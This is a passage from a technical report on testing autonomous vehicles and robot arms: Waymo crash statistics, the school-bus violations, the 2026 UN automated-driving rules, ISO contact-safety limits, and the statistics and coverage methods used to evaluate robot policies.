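The crash record is easier to check. In a peer-reviewed article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. They counted miles without a human driver through January 2025 and took Waymo's crashes from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The human benchmark came from crash data for the same cities, kinds of road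 and types of vehicle.

The taxis had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury. The largest gain was in collisions between vehicles at junctions:

| Junction crashes | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |

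Of the 11 types of crash in the comparison, the taxis did significantly worse than human drivers in none.

Small errors in the benchmark are unlikely to explain effects this large. The result is less precise for serious injuries because there were so few of them. For instance, two crashes where the benchmark predicts 13 are a reduction of 85%, but chance alone makes that compatible with a true reduction anywhere between about 45% and 98%. The 56.7 million miles driven are far too few to compare death rates. A driver who matched Kalra and Paddock's national average would expect 0.6 deaths over that distance, and would have none 54% of the time.

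Waymo employees wrote the article and supplied the mileage, although the crash reports are public. A more basic limit is that the miles come from several years of software versions and from areas Waymo chose to serve. They are good evidence that the service as a whole caused less harm than human drivers would have in the same places, but weaker evidence about the safety of a new version in a new city.

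### Taxis that passed school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo taxis illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year, including some after Waymo had told the district about a software fix.

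In December, Waymo filed a recall of about 3,000 vehicles. The remedy was new software, which the company said the whole fleet had received by 17 November. The district reported further violations after that date, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

None of this shows up in the crash comparison, because the taxis hit nobody. A child crossing in front of a stopped bus is rare enough that a fleet could pass hundreds of buses before the first injury. Testers would have to check the rule itself, which they could write in the temporal logic used for simulated searches:

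□ (red lights flashing → the taxi does not pass the bus).

A component test on images of buses might well have missed the problem, because the taxi in Atlanta apparently detected something and stopped. It failed when it drove on. A closed-loop test would also have missed this failure if the run had ended when the taxi stopped, so the test has to continue until the bus driver switches off the lights.

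The list of scenarios can be short. Suppose testers vary where the taxi comes from (behind, ahead, a side street or a driveway), whether the lights are yellow or already red when it arrives, whether the stop lasts 10 seconds, one minute or three, and whether another car drives around the bus. This gives 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations, few enough to simulate each one many times. Covering listed conditions is valuable here because the law already defines the situation, so testers don't have to discover it.

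The violations also recurred. After a fix, developers need to test the taxi in new encounters with stopped school buses, because the reported cases are no longer independent evidence once they have been used to develop the fix. If the taxi commits no violations in 299 independent encounters, developers can be 95% confident that it passes fewer than 1 in 100 stopped buses. A fleet that meets school buses every day could collect these encounters quickly, with a safety driver on board, before relying on the fix.

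Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally, so the school district had a test oracle that did not depend on Waymo. If a taxi misperceives a bus, its logs may show an uneventful drive, and a monitor that relies on the same perception would miss the violation.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The technical content appears in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), countries that apply the UN Regulation are bound by it and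 recognise each other's approvals, while the GTR is a template, and each country can decide whether to put it into its own law.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month", but an official of the UN working party told AFP (carried by CTV News) that he expected January 2027. The legal notice supports the later date. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) told member countries that the Regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, and that it takes effect the day it is adopted, which points to about 30 January 2027.

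The GTR has no such waiting period. The members of the 1998 agreement established it by consensus on 24 June, with three abstentions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026), but it has no effect in a country until that country acts. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations, although it may influence how American regulators judge safety evidence.

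The rules apply to systems that do all the driving within a defined operational design domain, including those that can ask a person to take over. They have these main parts:

| Part | What the manufacturer must do | How the authority checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manage safety from development to the end of service | Audits |
| Test environments | Show that simulation, track and road tests are credible | Assessment of the tools and methods |
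| Safety case | Argue from evidence that no unreasonable risk remains | Review, with the option of confirmatory tests |
| Monitoring in service | Report serious events, and regularly report broader trends | Follow-up on the reports |

Vehicles must also store data on how the automated system behaved, so that investigators can reconstruct an event.

The draft's driving requirements are broad. Sidley quotes one of them, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system. The system must also detect and respond to relevant objects, reduce the severity of crashes it cannot avoid, and obey traffic rules, which would cover the school buses. Overall, it must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

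### Simulation that an authority can trust

The manufacturer has to combine simulation, track tests and tests on real roads, because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. A simulator can run thousands of dangerous cut-ins, track tests show how the real brakes and sensors perform, and real roads present situations that testers didn't plan.

An amendment from June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, makes credible simulation a legal requirement in its own right. Manufacturers must document what each set of simulation tools is for and where its limits are. If engineers have compared simulated and real braking only on dry roads at up to 60 km/h, they could use the simulator for dry city streets, but even with realistic images, a result for a wet road at 90 km/h would be outside its documented scope.

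A simulator has to be checked separately for each use. When the brightness changed, a scaled-down car left its track far more often than its simulated twin, so agreement on average would have been a poor reason to trust the simulator for low sun. For a taxi, engineers might compare stopping distances, detection distances and the timing of each brake command in matched simulated and real runs, and state how much error the safety case can tolerate.

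The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, called these provisions extremely prescriptive in its comments to NHTSA on the January draft. Some cover the qualifications of the people who run the simulation, whereas the Alliance would rather have authorities judge the credibility of the output. It is right that a well-qualified team can build a poor simulator. But an assessor can compare simulated output with reality only where real-world measurements exist. Elsewhere, the assessor has to rely on how the team built and maintained the tools.

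An authority may also run its own confirmatory tests. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let the assessor choose scenarios based on the system's description and safety claims, and set them inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. Tests outside the domain are useful because the taxi should recognise that it has left its domain and respond safely.

Such tests are too few to measure a crash rate. If 50 scenarios produce no failures, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 6%. The tests are better suited to checking whether the manufacturer's results are accurate, which is the purpose the standards body SAE proposed in a comment recorded by GlobalAutoRegs. If 5% of the results in the safety case are wrong, repeating 50 randomly chosen tests has a 92% chance of exposing at least one wrong result.

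### How many scenarios are enough

The safety case has to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, and Inside Global Tech reports that regulators will audit the manufacturer's analysis to ensure that it does. The Alliance objects that the draft gives no guidance on how many scenarios are sufficient or how to quantify foreseeability, which in its view leaves manufacturers with an infinite test space. SAE partly answers this objection in its comment, where it says the assessor could ask the manufacturer for more scenarios or variations if the assessor decides they are necessary. Coverage would then depend on the assessor's judgement, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car.

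In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. Other drafters noted that an annex already lists animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether a car would have to respond to insects. They postponed the decision to a later meeting.

A separate guidance document, still unfinished, is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the May draft, it will add no new obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) reports that the World Forum will consider it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, about two months after the Regulation is due to take effect.

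As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, one proposed passage would require manufacturers to explain how they define the competent and careful driver. They could use a reference driver, a description of good driving behaviour, or both, and the passage does not favour any of these approaches. A model like NIEON would therefore be acceptable in principle, but a less attentive one might be too. In the cut-in example, a model driver who took one second longer to react would close the gap by 31 metres instead of 21. The system would then be excused for crashes at gaps of 22 to 31 metres, which would count as failures under the stricter model.

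A developer could make coverage easier to judge by reporting the share of listed conditions that the tests reached, the results for each condition, and the rate at which road tests still turn up new types of encounter. An authority could compare manufacturers on these measures even without a fixed minimum.

### Watching the fleet after approval

Monitoring in service matters more for driverless taxis than for most products, because some hazardous scenarios will be discovered only on the road. The UN rules require manufacturers to investigate and report safety-relevant events, and to use what they learn to update their hazard analysis.

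The number of crashes reported has to be divided by the miles driven, because ten injury crashes in 5 million miles is ten times the rate of ten in 50 million. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, therefore asked NHTSA to collect the miles driven with the system switched on. It also wants each report to record whether the car was outside its operational design domain, whether it had prompted a person to take over, and whether remote staff were involved.

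Even with good data, monitoring is slow to detect a small change. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a week and normally has one injury crash per million miles. If the rate doubles after an update, the expected number of crashes over the next four weeks rises from four to eight. An alarm set at eight crashes would miss the doubling 45% of the time, and would go off about 5% of the time even if the rate hadn't changed. Deaths are so rare that detecting a doubling in this fleet might take years.

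Developers therefore also have to track more frequent events, such as hard braking, near misses and traffic violations. The proposals for the UN guidance list references on safety performance indicators for this purpose. Tracking these events is useful only if they predict harm or break a rule that matters in itself. Illegally passing a school bus breaks such a rule even if there is no crash, so a reporting threshold based on injury or damage would miss it.

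The Alliance thinks the thresholds in the draft are already too broad. It complains that getting a bandage from a pharmacy might count as medical attention, and that a minor knock to a sensor can leave a driverless car needing a tow. It prefers the thresholds NHTSA already uses. Fewer trivial reports would make the serious ones easier to find, but a small crash can have the same cause as a fatal one. The regulator could still collect small crashes in a periodic summary.

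### Rules with few pass or fail limits

The drafters chose this approach deliberately. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria.

A fixed set of track tests would cover a tiny part of what a taxi meets, and manufacturers could tune their systems to pass it. Different vehicles also need different evidence, because a shuttle on a campus and a lorry on a motorway share few dangerous scenarios. In *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, whose research group contributed to the rules, describes the safety case and continuous learning from deployment as a departure from traditional vehicle regulation. NHTSA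 has acknowledged, in a passage the Alliance quotes, that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards "do not yet exist".

Sidley notes that the GTR sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The Alliance supported adoption but criticizes the GTR on several points. It says that nobody can currently measure "competent and careful" and that an absolute ban on causing collisions is unachievable. It wants measurable criteria for scenarios, and objects to authorities reviewing safety cases before cars go on the road, partly because no country yet has the technical capacity to review them in the depth the draft requires.

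Consumer Reports also wants objective criteria, but it favors independent review. It warns that without such review, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether the car is safe enough. This is a real risk in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A regulator that has no numerical limit and doesn't examine the manufacturer's safety argument has little to enforce until something goes wrong.

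Fixed limits would be easiest to add where the requirement is already a clear rule. An authority could require every taxi to wait for a stopped school bus in a published set of scenarios, and in others that it keeps secret so that developers cannot tune for them. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of US adults, 59% strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a similar idea, a "vision test" to show that driverless cars detect and respond to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver does.

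A limit on the rate of deaths would be much harder to apply before approval, for the reasons that Kalra and Paddock gave. An authority could instead approve a small fleet first and let it grow as the miles accumulate, with a limit on injury crashes at each stage. If the limit were the US injury rate of 2013, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough for the first stage. A good fleet might well have an injury in that distance, so a practical rule would allow a few injuries and require more miles.

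Countries can add such limits themselves. China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that her country's regulation builds on the draft GTR but has additional and more detailed provisions.

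## Robot arms, contact safety and task reliability

A robot arm that works beside people must not hurt them, and it must do its job, such as loading a machine or packing boxes, nearly every time. A factory may accept one dropped box in 200, but no crushed hands. Engineers therefore test contact safety by comparing the worst-case contact with a physical limit and looking for situations that could exceed that limit. They test reliability by counting successes in a sample of trials.

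### Distance and force

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its second part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the complete application, including the tool and the surroundings. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the standard with its 2011 edition and found that it now incorporates ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share space with people. The first part, on the robots themselves, excludes household robots, such as those for the kitchen, and service robots that deal with the public.

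ISO 10218 offers two main ways to let a person into the robot's workspace. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that speed and separation monitoring prevents contact by slowing the robot when a person approaches, while power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the impact weak.

For the first method, a binding annex gives the formula for the smallest safe distance. In the form that ISO/TS 15066 used, it is

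S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z.

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot takes to stop, and B is its braking distance. C allows for a hand that reaches past the sensor, and Z for measurement errors. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm stops in another 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres, and C and Z together are 0.2 metres. The distance is then

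1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 metres.

If a neural network that detects people misses a person in the first five images, at ten images per second, the reaction time grows by half a second and the required distance by 1.3 metres. Engineers can also work backwards from the available space to find the longest run of misses they can allow.

For the second method, the limits depend on the part of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the new standard keeps the limits of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. An impact shorter than half a second may reach twice the force allowed for sustained contact, except at the skull, forehead and face.

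To turn a force into a speed, ISO/TS 15066 treats body tissue as a spring of stiffness k. At the moment of greatest compression, the arm and the body part move together, and the spring has stored an energy of ½μv². Here v is the impact speed and

μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part. A spring under a force F stores F²/2k, so the highest permitted speed is

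v_max = F_max / √(μk).

For an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load, the specification's rule of thumb (half the moving mass plus the load) gives an effective mass of 12 kg. With the specification's values for the body, the limits are:

| Body region | Sustained force | Brief force | Highest impact speed, if the person can recoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
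| Forearm | 160 N | 320 N | 1.22 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 0.58 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | No higher limit | 0.13 m/s |

A hand trapped against a table can't recoil, so the reduced mass μ rises from 0.57 kg to the robot's full 12 kg. With this larger mass and the 140 N force limit for sustained contact, the highest permitted speed falls from 1.35 to 0.15 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues note that the speed formula in ISO/TS 15066 does not treat this case separately, and recommend that engineers do.

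The limits mark the onset of pain. They come largely from tests at the University of Mainz on 100 healthy adults, so they may not suit everyone. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the rule of thumb for the robot's mass was often too cautious but underestimated the danger in some arm positions.

These uncertainties are a good reason to measure forces and pressures during contact, and the 2025 edition requires integrators (the companies that set up a robot for its task) to do so. Hartmann and colleagues note that integrators have to choose the critical points from experience, and suggest using simulation to find them.

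A conventional speed limiter can enforce the limits whatever a learned component commands, but the learned component may still choose what the arm picks up. A heavier object raises the effective mass, and scissors shrink the contact area. Because pressure is also limited, halving the contact area halves the permitted force and speed. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that ISO/TS 15066 forbids sharp shapes on the surface of such a robot, but the robot can still pick up a knife. The contact tests therefore have to include the objects it might hold.

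### Covering the situations around a robot

A force gauge measures one impact, at one point and in one arm position. Testers also need to know which situations could lead to an impact. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, proposed measuring the range of external circumstances that a robot's tests cover.

In one example, a delivery robot leaves the road to avoid a pile-up, planning to stop on the grass before it reaches a group of children, but the grass is covered in snow and the robot keeps sliding. If the developers never thought of snow, neither the code nor the requirements deal with it, so tests could cover all the code and requirements without revealing the problem.

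Alexander and colleagues count situations at two scales. Macro coverage records what is present in a test. For a robot arm, this might be a person, a trolley and a second robot. Micro coverage records what happens during the run, for example that the person reaches across the arm's path while it carries a part. Macro coverage is easy to plan because testers can put the objects in the scene, but the person and the arm may never come near each other. Micro coverage counts the encounter itself, but testers have to predict which starting conditions will produce it.

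At either scale, testers can count single items, pairs or larger combinations. They then assume that the robot behaves the same way, or at least fails the same way, in all situations that count as one item. Alexander and colleagues call this the uniformity hypothesis, and argue that coverage is unconvincing without a reason to believe the hypothesis. That reason could come from accidents with similar systems or from a model of how the robot makes decisions. They also warn against relying on coverage alone, because a collection of easy tests could cover every item.

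Lesage and Alexander (2021), in *SASSI*, tried the idea on a simulated work cell where an arm moves between a bench and a spot welder. They replaced the safety cage with a sensor that stopped the arm when the operator entered. A hazard analysis identified five events to watch for: three hazards, such as a collision, and two unsafe actions, such as moving while someone is in the way. The runs differed in the positions of the arm and operator and in whether the arm's speed was restricted.

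To measure coverage, they broke the events into true-or-false conditions. A pair of conditions, such as "operator in the cell" and "arm near another object", has four possible combinations of values. Pair coverage is the share of these combinations, over all pairs of conditions, that the tests reached.

Lesage and Alexander compared random tests with five guided searches, each with 1,000 runs. All six methods triggered all five events and covered 54% to 55% of the pairs, so guidance brought no real benefit. The cell was so hazardous that only one search found a run without any of the five events, which made it poorly suited to comparing searches.

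The pair score is also hard to interpret because some of the missing states are impossible, such as the operator being at the bench and the welder at the same time. But grouping the runs by the events they triggered made them easier to review and revealed that the arm could reach outside the cell and hit the operator. The runs also exposed gaps in the hazard analysis, since some hazards occurred without any of the listed unsafe actions.

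Results for a simulated car were similar. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* found that situation coverage had only a very slight advantage over random tests in detecting planted faults. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) has since applied the approach to a drone in a mine. So far, the evidence supports using situation coverage to notice what the tests left out more than to find failures faster.

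### Searching for a worker's mistakes

People who work with a robot skip steps, swap them or hurry. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) used falsification to find mistakes of this kind that lead to an injury.

In the scenario, a worker fetches a part from a storage station and puts it in front of a robot arm, which processes it and loads it onto a driverless cart. At each step, the worker can walk to the other station, pick up a part, put it down, or wait. A normal cycle has six of these actions, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences. Three continuous parameters set the worker's walking speed and where on the table the part goes.

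The method has three phases:

1. It removes impossible sequences, such as putting down a part before picking it up. This leaves 266.
2. It simulates sequences with normal speed and placement, starting with those closest to the correct one. Closeness is the number of basic errors (adding, omitting, replacing or swapping an action) that separate the two.
3. It takes the riskiest sequences that are not yet over the limit, and varies speed and placement to raise the risk further.

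The risk score r at each moment depends on the robot's speed, its distance d from the worker in metres, and the contact force F:

- r = 0 if the robot is slower than a set speed, typically 0.25 metres per second
- r = e^(−d) if it is faster and not touching the worker
- r = 1 + F/F_max if it is faster and touching the worker

A fast robot scores 0.37 at one metre away and 0.90 at 10 centimetres. Huck and colleagues counted a sequence as hazardous if its score exceeded 1.7, which means a collision at more than 70% of the permitted force.

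They built safety flaws into the cell on purpose and compared two versions of the search with random choices from the same 266 sequences. The strict version always takes the riskiest sequence next, while the probabilistic version only favours risky ones. These are averages over ten test runs:

| Method | Hazardous sequences found in 300 simulations | In 500 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 26.7 |
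| Strict priority | 16.9 | 34.0 |
| Probabilistic priority | 11.9 | 23.7 |

With 500 simulations, the worst strict run found 30 hazardous sequences and the best random run found 29. With 300, the strict search had no advantage, probably because Huck and colleagues reserved 60% of the simulations for the second phase. A total of 500 gave that phase 300 simulations, enough to try all 266 sequences. A total of 300 gave it only 180, so the search never tried the 86 sequences furthest from normal behaviour. The hazards it did find were closer to normal behaviour than those found by random search, averaging 2.6 errors rather than 3.0. Such hazards probably matter more, because a worker is more likely to make two mistakes in a cycle than three.

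The 34 sequences may come from only a few flaws, since many sequences can end with the same hand under the same arm. Huck and colleagues did not have the computing time to search exhaustively, so nobody knows how many hazardous sequences the search missed. The worker in their tests never strays from the expected walking path.

The risk score can also miss a hazard. It is zero at any speed below 0.25 metres per second, but the arm in the earlier calculation could exceed the limit for a trapped hand at any speed above 0.15. Testers should lower the score's speed threshold wherever the arm can trap someone.

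Huck and colleagues assume that the robot always reacts the same way to the same behaviour, which is reasonable for a pre-programmed arm. A learned controller may move the arm differently in two runs that look alike, so testers would have to repeat each sequence.

### What twenty trials show

Developers increasingly train robot arms by imitation. A person guides the arm through a task many times, and a neural network, called a policy, learns to turn camera images into movements. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes a written instruction, such as "put the mug on the shelf", so one network can do many tasks.

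Developers usually measure task reliability as the success rate over trials on a real robot. Each trial takes minutes because someone has to put the objects back, so developers often run only ten or twenty. If a policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, the measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. With 45 successes in 50 trials, the interval still runs from about 78% to 97%.

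Comparing two policies takes even more trials. Suppose that the true success rates are 90% and 80%, and that developers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of trials for each policy is

n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² / 0.1² ≈ 200.

At three minutes per trial, 400 trials take 20 hours. If the developers run only 20 trials of each policy, the worse one will score higher about 13% of the time and tie about 12% of the time.

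The result applies only to the conditions of the trials, so 200 successes with the mug in nearly the same place are little evidence of how reliable the robot is when the mug is at the edge of the table.

### Blind trials and early stopping

The person running the trials can also affect the result. If they know which policy is new, they may put the mug in a slightly easier position or count a doubtful grasp as a success. The order of the trials matters too, because the light changes during the day and the gripper wears.

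Toyota Research Institute's team tried to control for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). A large behaviour model is a single policy trained on many tasks, in this case on about 1,700 hours of robot data. The team gave such models extra training on a particular task, then compared them with policies trained on that task alone. They ran the policies in random order, and the person at the robot did not know which one was in control. They ran about 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation.

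The broadly trained models generally did better, coped better with changed conditions, and needed a third to a fifth as much data to learn a new task. The team also found that details such as how they scaled the data could affect the results more than changing the network's design. Without enough trials, a developer could easily mistake such an effect, or chance, for the benefit of a new method.

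Even this study could not reliably detect small differences between policies on a single task. The team typically ran 50 real trials for each policy and task, which gives less than a one-in-three chance of distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one. The study's main conclusions rely on larger differences and on results that agree across many tasks.

A fixed number of trials is wasteful when the difference between two policies is large. If one policy succeeds in all of its first 20 trials and the other in only 5 of its first 20, another 180 trials each are unnecessary. But testers cannot simply check the results as they go and stop once the difference appears significant. If the policies are equally good and the tester checks at the 5% level after every tenth of the trials, the chance that at least one check wrongly shows a significant difference is about 19%.

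*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for comparing two robot policies that lets the tester check the results as trials accumulate. The tester sets a maximum number of trials in advance, and the test requires enough evidence at each step to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. In simulations and robot experiments, it needed up to about a third fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. The reduction is largest when one policy is clearly better. Comparing two policies whose success rates differ by only a few percentage points still takes hundreds of trials.

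Comparing two policies does not show that the better one is good enough. If a factory accepts at most one dropped box in 100, the developers need 299 trials in a row without a drop, or a larger sample with only a few drops.

### Moved cameras and changed instructions

Developers often compare VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which leading models succeed about 95% of the time. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made about 10,000 altered tasks for *LIBERO-Plus* by changing the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the arrangement of objects, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, and the noise in the image.

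Modest changes reduced success from 95% to below 30%. Models were most sensitive to changes in the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position. In a factory, someone might knock the camera or restart the arm from an unusual position on any working day.

Tests showed that the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether, which would explain why rewording it had little effect. In a scene where the robot always moves the same bowl, it can succeed without using the instruction. Testers can check for this by naming a different object in the same scene. If the arm still moves the bowl, the policy is responding to the scene alone.

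Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built *VLATest*, which generates scenes at random instead of altering an existing benchmark. It varies the objects, the number of distracting objects, the lighting and the camera position, and rewords the instructions. They tested seven models and concluded that none was robust enough for practical use. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are out of date, but the test method still applies to newer models.

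Neither study estimates a failure rate in service, but the results are useful for setting operating conditions. If success falls sharply once the camera has moved more than two centimetres, the developer can require a check of its position before each shift.

The two studies also score only whether the robot completes its task. A trial counts as a success even if the arm swings through the place where a person would stand before putting the mug on the shelf. Developers need to record speed, force and distance in the same trials, and report violations separately from task completion.

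### Trials inside a video model

Some developers now test policies inside a learned video simulator. The simulator is a video model that takes the robot's current camera image and next movement and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to these images, so the test is closed-loop. Testers can add a new object by editing the first image, without building a 3D model of it.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compares the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks. The simulator predicted well which versions would do better, both in familiar scenes and with new objects or backgrounds. It also predicted well which kinds of change would reduce performance most. The team also used it to look for unsafe behaviour.

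A correct ranking can help a developer choose between policies, but it does not show how reliable any of them is. If three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in reality and 60%, 50% and 40% of the time in the simulator, the correlation is perfect although every prediction is 30 percentage points too low. The measured real-world success rates are also uncertain, because 1,600 trials provide only about 40 for each combination of policy and task.

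A video simulator's errors can also depend on how familiar a movement is. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025), Quevedo, Liang and Yang found that their simulator underestimated policies' performance on movements similar to its training data and overestimated it on unfamiliar ones, although it still mostly ranked the policies correctly. Overestimation is the more dangerous error for a safety case. A video model trained on few failed grasps may show the mug rising with the gripper even when the real mug would slip.

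Developers can correct a simulator's average with a few real trials. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated trials. The developers repeat 50 of those trials on the real robot, and the policy succeeds in 82% of them, compared with 72% of the same 50 in simulation. Adding the 10-point difference to the simulated average gives a corrected estimate of 80%, whose uncertainty depends mainly on the 50 pairs. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used this approach with a conventional physics simulator and needed about 20% to 25% fewer real trials, a useful reduction that still left most of the real trials necessary.

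### Coverage of objects, relations and hazards

The altered benchmarks change a camera angle or an object, but danger often depends on the relations between things in the scene. For example, a knife in the gripper is harmless in an empty room but can injure a person nearby. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring how well tests cover such relations.

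They would have the system build a symbolic world model, an explicit description of the objects in a scene, their properties and how they relate. For a kitchen robot, this might contain "the gripper holds the knife" and "the person is within reach". The tests would then have to cover three kinds of item:

| Kind of item | Example for a kitchen robot |
|---|---|
| Objects, relations and changes between states | The person takes the knife from the gripper |
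| Known failures and hazardous combinations | The arm moves a knife while a hand is within reach |
| Boundaries of safe operation | The person stands just outside the minimum distance, or the detector is barely certain enough |

The last kind would also help developers decide when a monitor should hand over to a fallback controller.

The idea is close to situation coverage, especially at the micro scale. It mainly adds an explicit link to hazards and boundaries, and the use of large AI models, which could propose scenarios based on accident reports or safety rules. Conventional software would then check the scenarios for consistency before anyone ran them.

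A symbolic list is much easier to relate to a safety requirement than a list of neurons, but it can become very long. Ten objects with four possible relations between each ordered pair of objects give 10 × 9 × 4 = 360 items, and 64,620 pairs of items. Testers would have to choose among them, and could sensibly use the hazard analysis to do it.

The description can also be wrong. If the perception system misses a hand beside the knife, the symbolic model omits the hand, and the dangerous test counts as harmless. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can pass through an interface unnoticed. Testers can take the true positions from the software in a simulator, but on a real robot they would need an independent measurement, such as motion capture. Even a correct description leaves out anything that has no symbol, such as the shadow that caused TaxiNet's error.

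Zheng and colleagues propose a research agenda and offer no experiment to show that this kind of coverage finds more faults. To test whether it does, researchers could collect policies with known faults, preferably developers' real mistakes, and compare three methods using the same number of trials for each: aiming for symbolic coverage, using random scenes, and changing cameras, objects and instructions one at a time. They should count the distinct faults each method finds, including contact violations, and confirm a sample of them on a real arm. Random scenes are an essential baseline because they did about as well as situation coverage in the earlier experiments.

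Using the symbolic coverage score to decide when to stop testing would require stronger evidence. Researchers would have to take many policies that passed their tests, some with high coverage and some with low, and run each in new trials drawn from actual use. If the high-coverage policies failed at least as often as the low-coverage ones, the score would not be a good reason to stop testing.
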